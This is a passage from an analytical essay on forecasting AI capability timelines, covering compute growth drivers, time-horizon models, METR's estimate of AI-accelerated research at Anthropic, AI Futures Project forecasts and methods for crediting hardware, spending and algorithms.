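The growth factors come from a decade or more of data, but the 1,000-fold gap is only an assumption. The date is therefore an illustration, and so are the other two rows in this table:

| Gap in effective compute | Yearly growth | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 50-fold | 1.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 11.25-fold | 2.9 years |
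| 10,000-fold | 5-fold | 5.7 years |

Both extremes are plausible. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, and adding Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold for algorithms would bring combined growth to 50-fold a year. Annual growth of 1.4-fold in hardware, 1.8-fold in spending and twofold in algorithms would bring it to about fivefold.

Changing the growth rate alone often shifts the date less than changing the size of the gap. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that training compute will grow 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms will add another 4.5-fold for skills such as software engineering. Together they give about 16-fold growth a year, which would close the 1,000-fold gap in 2.5 years, less than five months sooner than the DeepMind figures. Making the gap ten times larger would add almost a year at the DeepMind growth rate.

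### From single numbers to distributions

A forecaster can replace each number with a range. In the example below, the hardware range is Epoch AI's, and the other ranges are rough judgements centred on the baseline. Each input is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by that factor.

| Input | Central value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, yearly growth | 1.5-fold | 1.36 to 1.66 |
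| Spending, yearly growth | 2.5-fold | 1.6 to 3.9 |
| Algorithms, yearly growth | 3-fold | 1.5 to 6 |
| Gap in effective compute | 1,000-fold | 100 to 10,000 |

A computer then picks one value at random from each range and calculates the wait. It might pick 1.4 for hardware, 2.0 for spending, 2.2 for algorithms and a gap of 2,000, which gives growth of 6.2-fold a year and a wait of 4.2 years. After thousands of draws, the forecaster sorts the results and reads off the 10% date, the median and the 90% date.

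If the errors in the three trends are independent, the 90% range for total growth is 4.9-fold to 26-fold a year. Multiplying all the low ends together, and all the high ends together, would give too wide a range, 3.3-fold to 39-fold, because the three are unlikely to be all low or all high at once.

But the errors are not independent, because the drivers are linked. If spending grows less than expected, the others probably will too. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of drivers, the range for growth widens to between 3.9-fold and 32-fold. The waits come out as follows:

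| What is uncertain | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gap | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| Gap and growth, drivers independent | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Gap and growth, drivers correlated | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |

The range in the last row runs from late 2028 to the middle of 2031. Correlation between the drivers makes the late end almost five months later and hardly affects the early end, because unexpectedly slow growth lengthens the wait more than equally unexpected fast growth shortens it. A forecaster who treats the drivers as independent will therefore mainly underestimate how late the capability could come.

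Each draw also holds growth constant for the whole wait. Suppose instead that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year for two years and then only 3.6-fold a year, because spending growth falls to 1.2-fold and algorithmic growth to twofold. A 1,000-fold gap then takes 3.6 years to close instead of 2.9, a delay of about nine months. A 10,000-fold gap takes 5.4 years instead of 3.8, a delay of about 19 months. The delay is longer for the harder capability because more of the growth it needs falls in the slow period.

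### Tying the time horizon to R&D compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, applies this reasoning to METR's time horizon. It directly forecasts the length of tasks that models can complete, so it doesn't need a value for the gap in effective compute.

They start by assuming that the horizon, H, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A. Let ε be the elasticity of the horizon, meaning the percentage by which it rises when effective compute rises by 1%. With g for growth rates (as natural logarithms),

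g_H = ε × (g_C + g_A)

They then use the Jones equation for research, with experimental compute X as the only input. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute:

g_A = r × g_X

where r is the return to research. If a laboratory divides its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then C and X both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute, g_K. Substituting gives

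g_H = ε × (1 + r) × g_K

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly steady rates. If r is constant, ε must also have been constant. Under the model, halving the growth rate of R&D compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

The paper estimates ε at about 0.454 and takes a value of about 0.95 for r from earlier work on OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of 0.89. If a laboratory's R&D compute tripled every year, its horizon would grow 2.6-fold a year and would take 4.7 years to lengthen 100-fold. If the growth rate of compute halved, to 1.7-fold a year, the same improvement would take 9.5 years.

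Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers used nearly the same training methods for every size. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute, where a constant ε appears as a straight line.

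A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within the separate series, over a range in which training compute grew about 10,000-fold. The trend flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, which left the largest ones short of data. After the researchers corrected for this, the slope explained 95%.

They don't consider this decisive, since the test covers only two families and other theories also predict a straight line. The test also doesn't cover the link between experimental compute and new algorithms, because the methods within each family stay the same.

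### How long a slowdown would delay a one-month horizon

To get dates, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would grow after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and then more slowly.

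If compute kept growing on its past trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon starts shorter and has further to grow, so more of its growth falls after 2028.

The delays could be even longer if ε falls as compute rises, an assumption that fits the flattening in the data slightly better. In that version of the model, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. If they have two thirds of the weight in research, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

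The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, close to the DeepMind figure of three. The 3.5-fold estimate includes post-training, unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold. But the 95% interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the match does little to narrow the range.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The model excludes self-sustaining acceleration by assuming that research speed depends only on experimental compute. In the model, an AI that did the work of 1,000 researchers would not speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results hold only until such acceleration begins.

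METR has since found that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. METR staff spent about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and three times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, and reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

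Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. The report also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, broadly agreed with the findings but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

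METR also thinks the figure could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, because further automation could speed up research even more.

If the finding is right, it changes the baseline a great deal. Each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the index, so doubling the index's pace means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. Effective compute would then grow 127-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and the 1,000-fold gap would close in 1.4 years. The gap would close in 2.2 years at 1.3 times the old pace, and in just under one year at three times the old pace.

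But it isn't clear that the doubled pace will last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers to produce that pace. Hardware and spending are growing no faster than before, so all the extra growth must come from algorithms improving perhaps 2.5 to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, Cotra estimates that researchers are working four to nine times as fast.

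Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may now be about tenfold, although she is very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, about twelvefold, for their own productivity gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered them with little thought, and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a gain for the whole company.

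A defender of the Whitfill model could reply that METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's total compute may have grown more than fivefold in 2025, and if much of the increase went to experiments, the model would predict some acceleration without any help from AI. This could account for part of the change, but not for the 80% that METR attributes to AI. The model is also still useful for forecasting what happens if AI's help stops increasing because labs have to wait for chips to test every new idea.

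### Faster horizons and changed budgets

The model also relies on a steady past trend in which the horizon doubled about every seven months, but the horizons METR has measured have grown faster since 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Compute growth alone doesn't explain that speed. OpenAI's compute grew between 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold in 2025. If its R&D compute grew at the same rate, a multiplier of 0.89 implies a doubling time of roughly six to eight months. A four-month doubling time would have required R&D compute to grow more than tenfold in a year.

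One possible reply is that the faster trend is temporary and comes from the burst of post-training behind reasoning models. If that burst is ending, the older trend may be the better guide to the years after 2028. Another reply is to re-estimate the multiplier from recent data alone. The proportional rule would still apply, but the horizon would reach a 160-hour working month sooner, perhaps before spending slows. Going from 20 hours to 160 takes three doublings, or one year at four months each. The original forecast's four-year delay would then disappear for the 50% horizon, although longer horizons and higher reliability could still be delayed.

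OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since September 2025, and the company has had trouble raising money. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but a slowdown around 2028 looks at least as plausible as it did before, because SemiAnalysis now forecasts less chip spending. In the model, if the growth of available compute fell from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the growth of the horizon would still roughly halve. Whitfill and colleagues published a web application that converts any spending path into a path for the horizon, so forecasters can replace the old plans with newer ones.

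Timing is harder to correct for. The model assumes that progress slows as soon as compute growth does, and its authors calculate that progress adjusts within months when compute is growing quickly. Redwood Research also expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, because of limits on investment or chip factories, but guessed that AI progress would slow only two or three years later. With that lag, a slowdown in compute growth that began in 2028 would have little effect on anything due before 2030.

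### Which tasks the horizon describes

A forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on certain software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's usual tasks. A 20-fold difference shifts the forecast date by 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by two and a half years if it doubles every seven. The longer shift is greater than those produced by many of the disagreements about spending.

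Redwood Research thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work than on METR's tasks, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. He reports that the 80% horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend predicted.

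If real work stays a constant factor of three behind the benchmark, a forecaster only has to add about six months at a four-month doubling time. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark's growth rate is the wrong one to extrapolate. Naam's data describe actual use inside OpenAI and Google, but his growth comparison covers only about four months at OpenAI, and he had little comparable information from Anthropic. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from late November, that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

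A dangerous capability could fall on either side of this divide. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, so a forecast for cyberattacks should give more weight to the longer horizons. Running an organisation or a laboratory over several months is closer to the messy work that Naam describes.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed forecasts, and its dates have changed a lot in a year. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The faster horizon trend was a major reason for these changes.

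At that point the forecast still depended on guessing which horizon an Automated Coder needs. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is based on AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simple form assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals.

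Kokotajlo put current uplift at twofold, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20-fold. The doubling time applies to the uplift in excess of 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The forecast date depends on which measurement of uplift the forecaster believes. Anthropic's staff reported fourfold uplift in a survey, and AI Futures Project calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. Those inputs would put the Automated Coder in late spring 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift, taken from a METR study, is only 1.04-fold. Combined with the five-month doubling time, that figure would move the date to spring 2030. The three methods gave very similar dates in August, but one person chose the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is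 weaker evidence than it looks.

These forecasts include slower growth in computing and staff in later years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect both to slow progress, before counting any help from AI. AI Futures Project says this stretches the late side of its distributions, as slow growth does in the simulation above. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects regulation or pauses would need to add that delay separately.

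METR's report on Anthropic changed the picture within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They compared several ways of extrapolating to the superhuman researcher:

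| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

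Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, either METR's estimate or the company's own surveys and ratings, so an error in that information would shift several of their results together. The full model gives later dates when the group requires it to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May as well as a 1.7-fold acceleration in November.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. The model may have been wrong, but METR's estimate may be wrong too. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if the acceleration were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the probability that the acceleration is real would rise only to 25%. If METR would report the figure just 2% of the time when the acceleration was not real, the probability would rise to 62%. The group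 had other reasons for its beliefs besides the model, and METR saw evidence that it couldn't publish, so a large update may be justified, but its size depends mostly on how much the forecaster trusts METR's judgement.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier, from what the companies were already saying.

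### Forecasts that expect slower progress

Other published views put less weight on AI speeding up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, before METR's report. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median date for AGI as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

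A slight change to one input can't reconcile that date with the baseline. At 11.25-fold growth a year, effective compute would rise by a factor of more than 10²⁴ before 2050. The experts must expect growth to slow drastically, or think that some necessary ability doesn't come from effective compute. If spending stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, hardware gains of 1.4-fold a year would still raise effective compute about 3,000-fold by 2050. A dangerous capability could also arrive decades before AGI in this sense, because an AI can be expert at attacking networks and still be worse than people at many office jobs.

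Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and compute, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. If effective compute grew at the baseline rate for one more year and the growth rate then halved, to about 3.4-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gap would take 4.7 years to close instead of 2.9. That would move the date to mid-2031, close to the late end of the simulated range.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, holds that current language models won't lead to human-level intelligence at any scale. If he is right, no value of G is large enough to reach that threshold, and the date depends on when somebody finds a different method. Growth in effective compute may help people find one, but it doesn't predict when they will. His objection has less force for narrower dangers, which don't require a model to match people at everything. OpenAI's Astra, for example, met the company's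 Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

A forecaster who isn't sure whether LeCun is right about a given capability can assign a probability to it. If there is a 20% chance that current methods will never reach the threshold, and the correlated simulation applies otherwise, the 10% date moves only from 1.9 to 2.0 years and the median from 2.9 to 3.2 years. But there is no longer a 90% date, because the probability of arrival never rises above 80%.

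## Working out how much each driver contributes

Whether cheaper hardware or organisations' choices matter more depends on whether "contribute" means a driver's share of measured growth or the delay if that driver stopped. In the baseline forecast, spending accounts for a little over twice as much growth as hardware. But if spending stopped growing, the delay would be three to five times as long as if hardware stopped improving.

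### Shares of measured growth

The drivers' yearly growth factors multiply together, so their logarithms add. A driver's share of growth is therefore the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the logarithms for all the drivers. On this measure, a driver that grows fourfold a year counts twice as much as one that doubles.

Epoch AI used this method to explain the growth of training compute. Its data cover 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A model's training compute depends on how fast its chips are, how many the developer used and how long the run lasted, so Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each:

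| Cause | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 0.34 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 0.43 | 33% |

The three trends multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, while training compute grew 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, because developers disclose different facts about different models. The shares also depend on the sample, and growth in the number of chips accounts for 48% when only the five largest models at each date are included. Developers may also have got better at keeping their chips busy. That would be a fourth cause, with a share of about 7%, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models.

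More chips and longer runs together make up 73% of the growth, and the accounting identity counts both as spending because a developer pays for every hour that each chip runs. Spending's true share is probably higher, because faster chips also cost more. If chip prices rose 15% a year, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia, then price-performance rose only 1.23-fold and its share drops from 27% to 16%. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute to spending over the longer period since 2010.

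Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because a longer run has to start earlier to finish by a given date, with older chips and methods. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^g a year, a run of L years delivers effective compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure and expects the longest runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute would grow only 2.4-fold a year if chips kept getting faster and more numerous at their past rates. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

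The same method works for effective compute. Genewein and colleagues use growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, whose natural logarithms are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10. Dividing each logarithm by their sum, 2.42, gives shares of 17%, 38% and 45%.

The share for algorithms is the least certain. It is 34% if algorithmic efficiency grows twofold a year and 64% if it grows tenfold, while hardware's share falls from 20% to 11%. Laboratories choose how much algorithmic research to pay for, but that research also depends on hardware, because researchers test their ideas on the same chips that hardware progress makes cheaper. Crediting organisations with all the algorithmic progress as well as the spending, or 83% of the total, would therefore overstate their contribution.

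### The delay if one driver stopped

The baseline forecast had a 1,000-fold gap in effective compute, which takes 2.9 years to close at 11.25-fold growth a year. To find the delay from stopping one driver, the forecaster sets its growth factor to 1 and repeats the calculation. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, so if the other drivers carry on as before:

- without hardware progress, growth is 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year and the wait is 6.91/2.01 = 3.4 years
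- without growth in spending, it is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year and the wait is 6.91/1.50 = 4.6 years
- without better algorithms, it is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75-fold a year and the wait is 6.91/1.32 = 5.2 years.

Stopping a driver with share s lengthens a wait of T years to T/(1 − s). The delay rises faster than the share because the remaining drivers must supply all the progress needed. Here the delays are about 7, 21 and 28 months. They add up to 4.7 years, which is longer than the original wait, so they can't be treated as shares.

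Genewein and colleagues make a similar calculation for the cost of running a model. They estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Treating the drivers as independent is reasonable when projecting how much cheaper existing abilities will become over a few years. It is riskier when projecting new abilities, which may need larger experiments to discover.

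### When algorithms depend on compute

Some algorithmic advances, which Epoch AI calls compute-dependent, do little for small models or even make them worse. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that a limit on compute would therefore also keep developers from discovering such methods.

The Whitfill model assumes an extreme form of this dependence, in which algorithmic growth is proportional to compute growth. In the baseline, compute grows 3.75-fold a year (a natural logarithm of 1.32) and algorithms improve threefold (1.10), so algorithms grow at 0.83 times the rate of compute. If hardware stops improving, compute growth falls to 0.92 and algorithmic growth to 0.83 × 0.92 = 0.76. The total is then 1.68, and the wait is 6.91/1.68 = 4.1 years. If spending stops growing instead, compute growth falls to 0.41 and algorithmic growth to 0.34. The total is then about 0.74, or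 2.1-fold a year, and the wait is 9.3 years.

Algorithmic progress wouldn't slow that abruptly, because the laboratories would still have all the chips they had bought. Under the Jones equation for research, with λ equal to 1, the slowdown is gradual and the wait after a spending stop is about eight years. Hardware progress might also slow, as Todd argues. Under the earlier formula for hardware on a flat research budget, the wait is about 10 years if sustaining progress had required 7% more research effort a year, and about 18 years if it had required 30% more.

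| Assumption | Wait if hardware stops improving | Wait if spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers are independent | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| Algorithms slow at once, in proportion to compute | 4.1 years | 9.3 years |
| Algorithms slow gradually | 3.9 years | 8 years |
| Algorithms and hardware both slow gradually | not applicable | 10 to 18 years |

The evidence favours some dependence, so the wait would probably be longer than 4.6 years if spending stopped. But the longer estimates hold only if researchers can't make up for missing compute. If AI systems take over much of the research and find ways to learn more from each experiment, the wait could fall back towards 4.6 years.

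The delay also depends on when the spending stop happens. If it happened two years from now, only an eightfold gap would remain by then, even if algorithmic progress slowed immediately. The total wait would be 4.8 years, and the delay would fall from more than six years to less than two.

An input can have a large weight in a formula and still make little difference to the forecast date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) varies the weight of labour in AI research between 12% and 35%, and gives computing the rest. Changing the weights shifts the date only modestly, because both inputs grow quickly in the model, with automation adding to labour. The weights would matter much more if one input stopped growing.

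### Why the order matters

When drivers interact, it is unclear how much each contributed even to past growth. Suppose a developer replaces an LSTM trained on 10¹⁵ FLOP with a transformer trained on 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 30-fold increase in compute. The transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at the smaller scale and 26 times as efficient at the larger one, so effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, rises 30 × 26 = 780-fold.

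If the developer buys the compute first, it brings a 30-fold gain and the transformer then adds 26-fold. If the developer switches to the transformer first, that brings only 6.3-fold, and the extra compute is responsible for the remaining 124-fold. The credit changes accordingly:

| Order of changes | Compute's share | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 51% | 49% |
| Transformer first | 72% | 28% |
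| Average of the two | 62% | 38% |

The last row gives the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Each driver's share is the amount it adds when it changes, averaged over every order in which the drivers could change. Two drivers have two possible orders, and three have six. The shares always add up to the total, and two drivers that have the same effect in every order get equal shares.

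In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied the method to image classifiers, dividing improvements in accuracy among algorithms, compute and training data. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to the later ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Their share was between 25% and 70% in most of the comparisons, so the estimate depends heavily on which two models are compared.

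Researchers in other fields have separated the drivers by experiment. Ho and colleagues describe one such experiment on programs that solve logic puzzles, in which researchers ran 2019 software on hardware from around 1999 and old software on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so hardware and algorithms had contributed about equally. Nobody can repeat this with frontier models because old hardware is too slow. At 1.5-fold a year, hardware improved about 290-fold from 2012 to 2026, so a three-month training run would take more than 70 years on 2012 chips bought with the same money.

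For language models, Ho and colleagues found that compute contributed more than algorithms between 2012 and 2023. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) shows that compute's measured contribution depends heavily on what is being compared. Across 809 models, differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But for GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the sample, compute accounts for 88% of the score.

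The second figure probably exaggerates compute's role in frontier progress. Mertens and colleagues compare GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which was released 19 months earlier and used about one five-thousandth of the compute. They evidently leave out GPT-4, a stronger model that came out before Llama 2. They estimate a 7.5-fold gain from methods shared across the industry, so the 5,000-fold growth in compute accounts for 81% of the combined gain on a log scale. If compute had grown at its usual rate of fivefold a year, it would have increased only 13-fold in 19 months, and its share would be 56%.

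Better methods matter more for developers behind the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low score on the same test fell 50-fold over the period Mertens and colleagues studied.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the starting method used for comparison, and can even be zero. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger transformers of one modern design. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but the same models are always twice as efficient as plain transformers, so yearly growth by that comparison is zero.

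### Credit and cause

The Shapley value divides the credit for past changes but doesn't explain their causes. Spending may have grown partly because cheaper chips made AI products profitable. Suppose that without hardware progress, investors would have raised spending only twofold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If algorithmic progress also slowed in proportion to compute, stopping hardware progress would then lengthen the wait to 5.4 years instead of 4.1. The Shapley shares would not change, because the measured growth factors would be the same.

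Spending on AI also pays for chip research, so cause can run the other way too. To separate these effects, researchers need cases in which one driver changed for an unrelated reason. American export controls may be one such case, because they raised the price of computing for Chinese laboratories without directly changing their budgets. But those laboratories also copy American methods, so their algorithms could keep improving anyway. The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues suggest would give cleaner evidence about research, though not about why investors spend.

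### When hardware matters most

As long as spending is growing quickly, closing the 1,000-fold gap takes only a month or two longer if hardware improves 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold.

Once spending plateaus and laboratories have taken what chips they can from other uses, only better hardware can keep compute growing. If algorithmic progress also depends on compute, all further progress depends on hardware. The same drop in hardware growth from 1.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year would then lengthen the wait from 9.3 years to 11.2. Forecasters who expect budgets to level off before a dangerous capability arrives should therefore study chip manufacturing and memory prices closely, while those who expect the capability within two years can mostly rely on the past trend.

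Hardware also accounts for more of the growth over longer periods. Genewein and colleagues put hardware growth at about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, which compounds to nearly 40 billion-fold. Ten years of spending growth at 2.5-fold a year compounds to about 10,000-fold. Recent budgets explain why training runs have grown so fast lately, but the same money would have bought very little computing at 1960s prices.

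### Mistakes that move the credit

Several easy mistakes give one driver credit that belongs to another:

- Counting longer training runs as hardware progress. In Epoch AI's decomposition this would raise hardware's share from 27% to 59%, and the forecaster would expect the trend to continue after runs stop getting longer.
- Dividing up percentages instead of logarithms. Growth of 50%, 150% and 200% a year seems to give hardware one eighth of the credit, when its logarithmic share is one sixth.
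- Using investment in AI hardware generally as if it were spending on training. If training spending grows 3.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, its share rises from 38% to 45%, and hardware's falls to 15%.
- Multiplying improvements that researchers measured one at a time. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.
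- Relying on one starting year. Epoch AI finds that chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year in data from 2017 onwards, compared with 1.4-fold from 2018. If the other two trends stayed the same, that one extra year would raise the share of faster chips from 27% to 33%.

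## Checking the method against past forecasts

Splitting growth into drivers also lets us test old forecasts fairly. A forecaster can name roughly the right year by luck if one driver grows faster than expected and another more slowly. Checking the drivers one at a time shows which estimates were wrong.

### Computers and brains

The earliest forecasts of this kind assumed that human-level AI would arrive around when computers matched the speed of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec put that speed at about 10¹³ operations per second. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, explains that he compared the retina with machine-vision software and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 10¹⁶. In 1988 Moravec forecast strong AI for 2010, and in 2001 Kurzweil forecast it for 2023, according to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about a later model.

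The hardware that Moravec and Kurzweil forecast arrived roughly on time. Seven gaming chips of the kind used to train AlexNet in 2012 had a combined peak speed above 10¹³ operations per second, and by 2018 the American supercomputer Summit ran at 20 times Kurzweil's figure. Their threshold was wrong because they estimated the speed needed to run a mind, when most of the difficulty was in training one.

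A better comparison is the total computation a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 18 years. GPT-4's training used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI released it in 2023, the year Kurzweil had named. The model still could not do everything an 18-year-old can, so even this threshold was too low for the methods of the time.

In 2012, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a much higher requirement, the computation needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. They thought this would remain out of reach even if Moore's law lasted another century.

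Biological estimates barely narrow down the compute threshold. At Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, an 18-year childhood takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so these estimates differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. Even at the baseline growth of 11.25-fold a year, effective compute would take 28 years to grow by that factor.

### OpenAI's trend and Carey's ceiling

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", measured training compute directly. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of training and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within about 10%. OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough to measure a 300,000-fold growth in training compute.

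OpenAI originally estimated that the compute used to train headline AI results doubled every 3.5 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that text, but OpenAI's page now gives 3.4 months. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. It thought the trend could last several more years because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

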